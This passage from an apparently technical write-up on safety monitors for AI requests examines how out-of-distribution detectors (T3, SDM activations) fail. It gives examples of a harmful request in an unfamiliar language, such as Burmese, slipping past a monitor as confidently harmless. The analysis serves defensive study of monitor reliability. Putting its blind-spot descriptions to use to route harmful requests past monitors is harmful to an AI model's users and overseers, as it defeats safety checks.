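T3 is also limited in live use because two of its four features depend on the other prompts in the test. Without these two features, the share of safe prompts flagged at 95% detection rose from between 0.1% and 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. Judging by their formulas, the two features seem to work best when unfamiliar prompts arrive together. If a Burmese request has many other Burmese requests nearby, its ball is small and contains no English reference prompts. But the ball of a single Burmese request among thousands of English ones extends to the English requests and contains about the usual share of reference prompts, so the request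 would look normal on both features.

Ganguly and colleagues suggest using T3 as a quick screen and passing requests near the boundary to a model that can reason about intent. This resembles the two-score arrangement and is more defensible than treating every unusual request as harmful.

### A CDF that does measure familiarity

The logistic and normal CDFs inside common activation functions contain no information about a monitor's training data. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, builds an activation function around a CDF that does. The SDM activation replaces the softmax at the output of a classifier. It uses a small adapter network to turn each input into a feature vector and class scores $z_i$, and then computes

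$$\text{SDM}(z)_i = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}}.$$

The similarity $q$ comes from a list of the training examples in order of their distance from the input. It counts how many in a row, from the nearest onwards, have the same label as the prediction and were themselves classified correctly. The quantity $d$ depends on $r$, the distance to the nearest training example:

$$d = \min_c\,\bigl[1 - F_c(r)\bigr],$$

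where $F_c$ is the CDF of this distance among held-out calibration examples of class $c$. If 90% of the calibration examples in each class are closer to the training data than the new input is, $d$ is 0.1. This is almost the same calculation as a conformal $p$-value, but here the result changes the stated probability instead of triggering a flag.

Suppose that a monitor gives "harmless" a score of 3 and "harmful" a score of 0. The figures are calculated from the formula.

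| Request | $q$ | $d$ | Probability of "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any request, with an ordinary softmax | – | – | 95% |
| Close to many harmless training examples | 50 | 0.9 | 99.998% |
| Farther away, with no matching neighbour | 0 | 0.5 | 74% |
| Farther away than every calibration example | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A harmful Burmese request in the last row would now score 50%, so it would go to the next check in a cascade instead of passing as confidently harmless.

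Schmaltz tested the method on film reviews and short true-or-false statements, not on safety monitors. In the first task, a classifier trained on film reviews judged whether social media posts were positive or negative. The classifier is built on Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter language model. The SDM method accepts a prediction only if its stated probability and the similarity of its neighbours are both high enough for a target accuracy of 95%. The other methods in the table accept a prediction if its probability is at least 95%.

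| Method | Familiar reviews rejected | Social media posts rejected | Accuracy on accepted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no adapter | 2% | 4% | 78% |
| Temperature scaling, no adapter | 10% | 21% | 84% |
| Softmax with adapter | 16% | about 90% | 85% |
| Bayesian last layer | 18% | 93% | 94% |
| SDM | about 32% | over 98% | 100% |

SDM rejected nearly all the unfamiliar posts and made no mistakes on the few it accepted. It also rejected about a third of the familiar reviews. At that rate, a monitor that handles a million requests a day would raise about 320,000 false alarms. The Bayesian last layer rejected almost as many of the posts and far fewer of the reviews, and its accuracy was only a point below the target. A fair comparison of the two as detectors would fix the same false-alarm rate for both.

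On the true-or-false statements, SDM with Phi-3.5 accepted 12% of the test items and was right about all of them. With a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, the procedure found no threshold that met the 95% target on the calibration data, so it rejected everything. An operator would at least know, before using the classifier on new data, that it was not good enough.

SDM's distances depend on features that the adapter learns from the labels of the familiar task. Li and colleagues found that a network that was never trained to distinguish dogs from cats can give dogs features similar to those of cats. In the same way, the adapter might place a harmful Burmese request among harmless English ones. Both $q$ and $d$ would then be high, and the SDM activation would raise the monitor's confidence in "harmless" from 95% to 99.998%.
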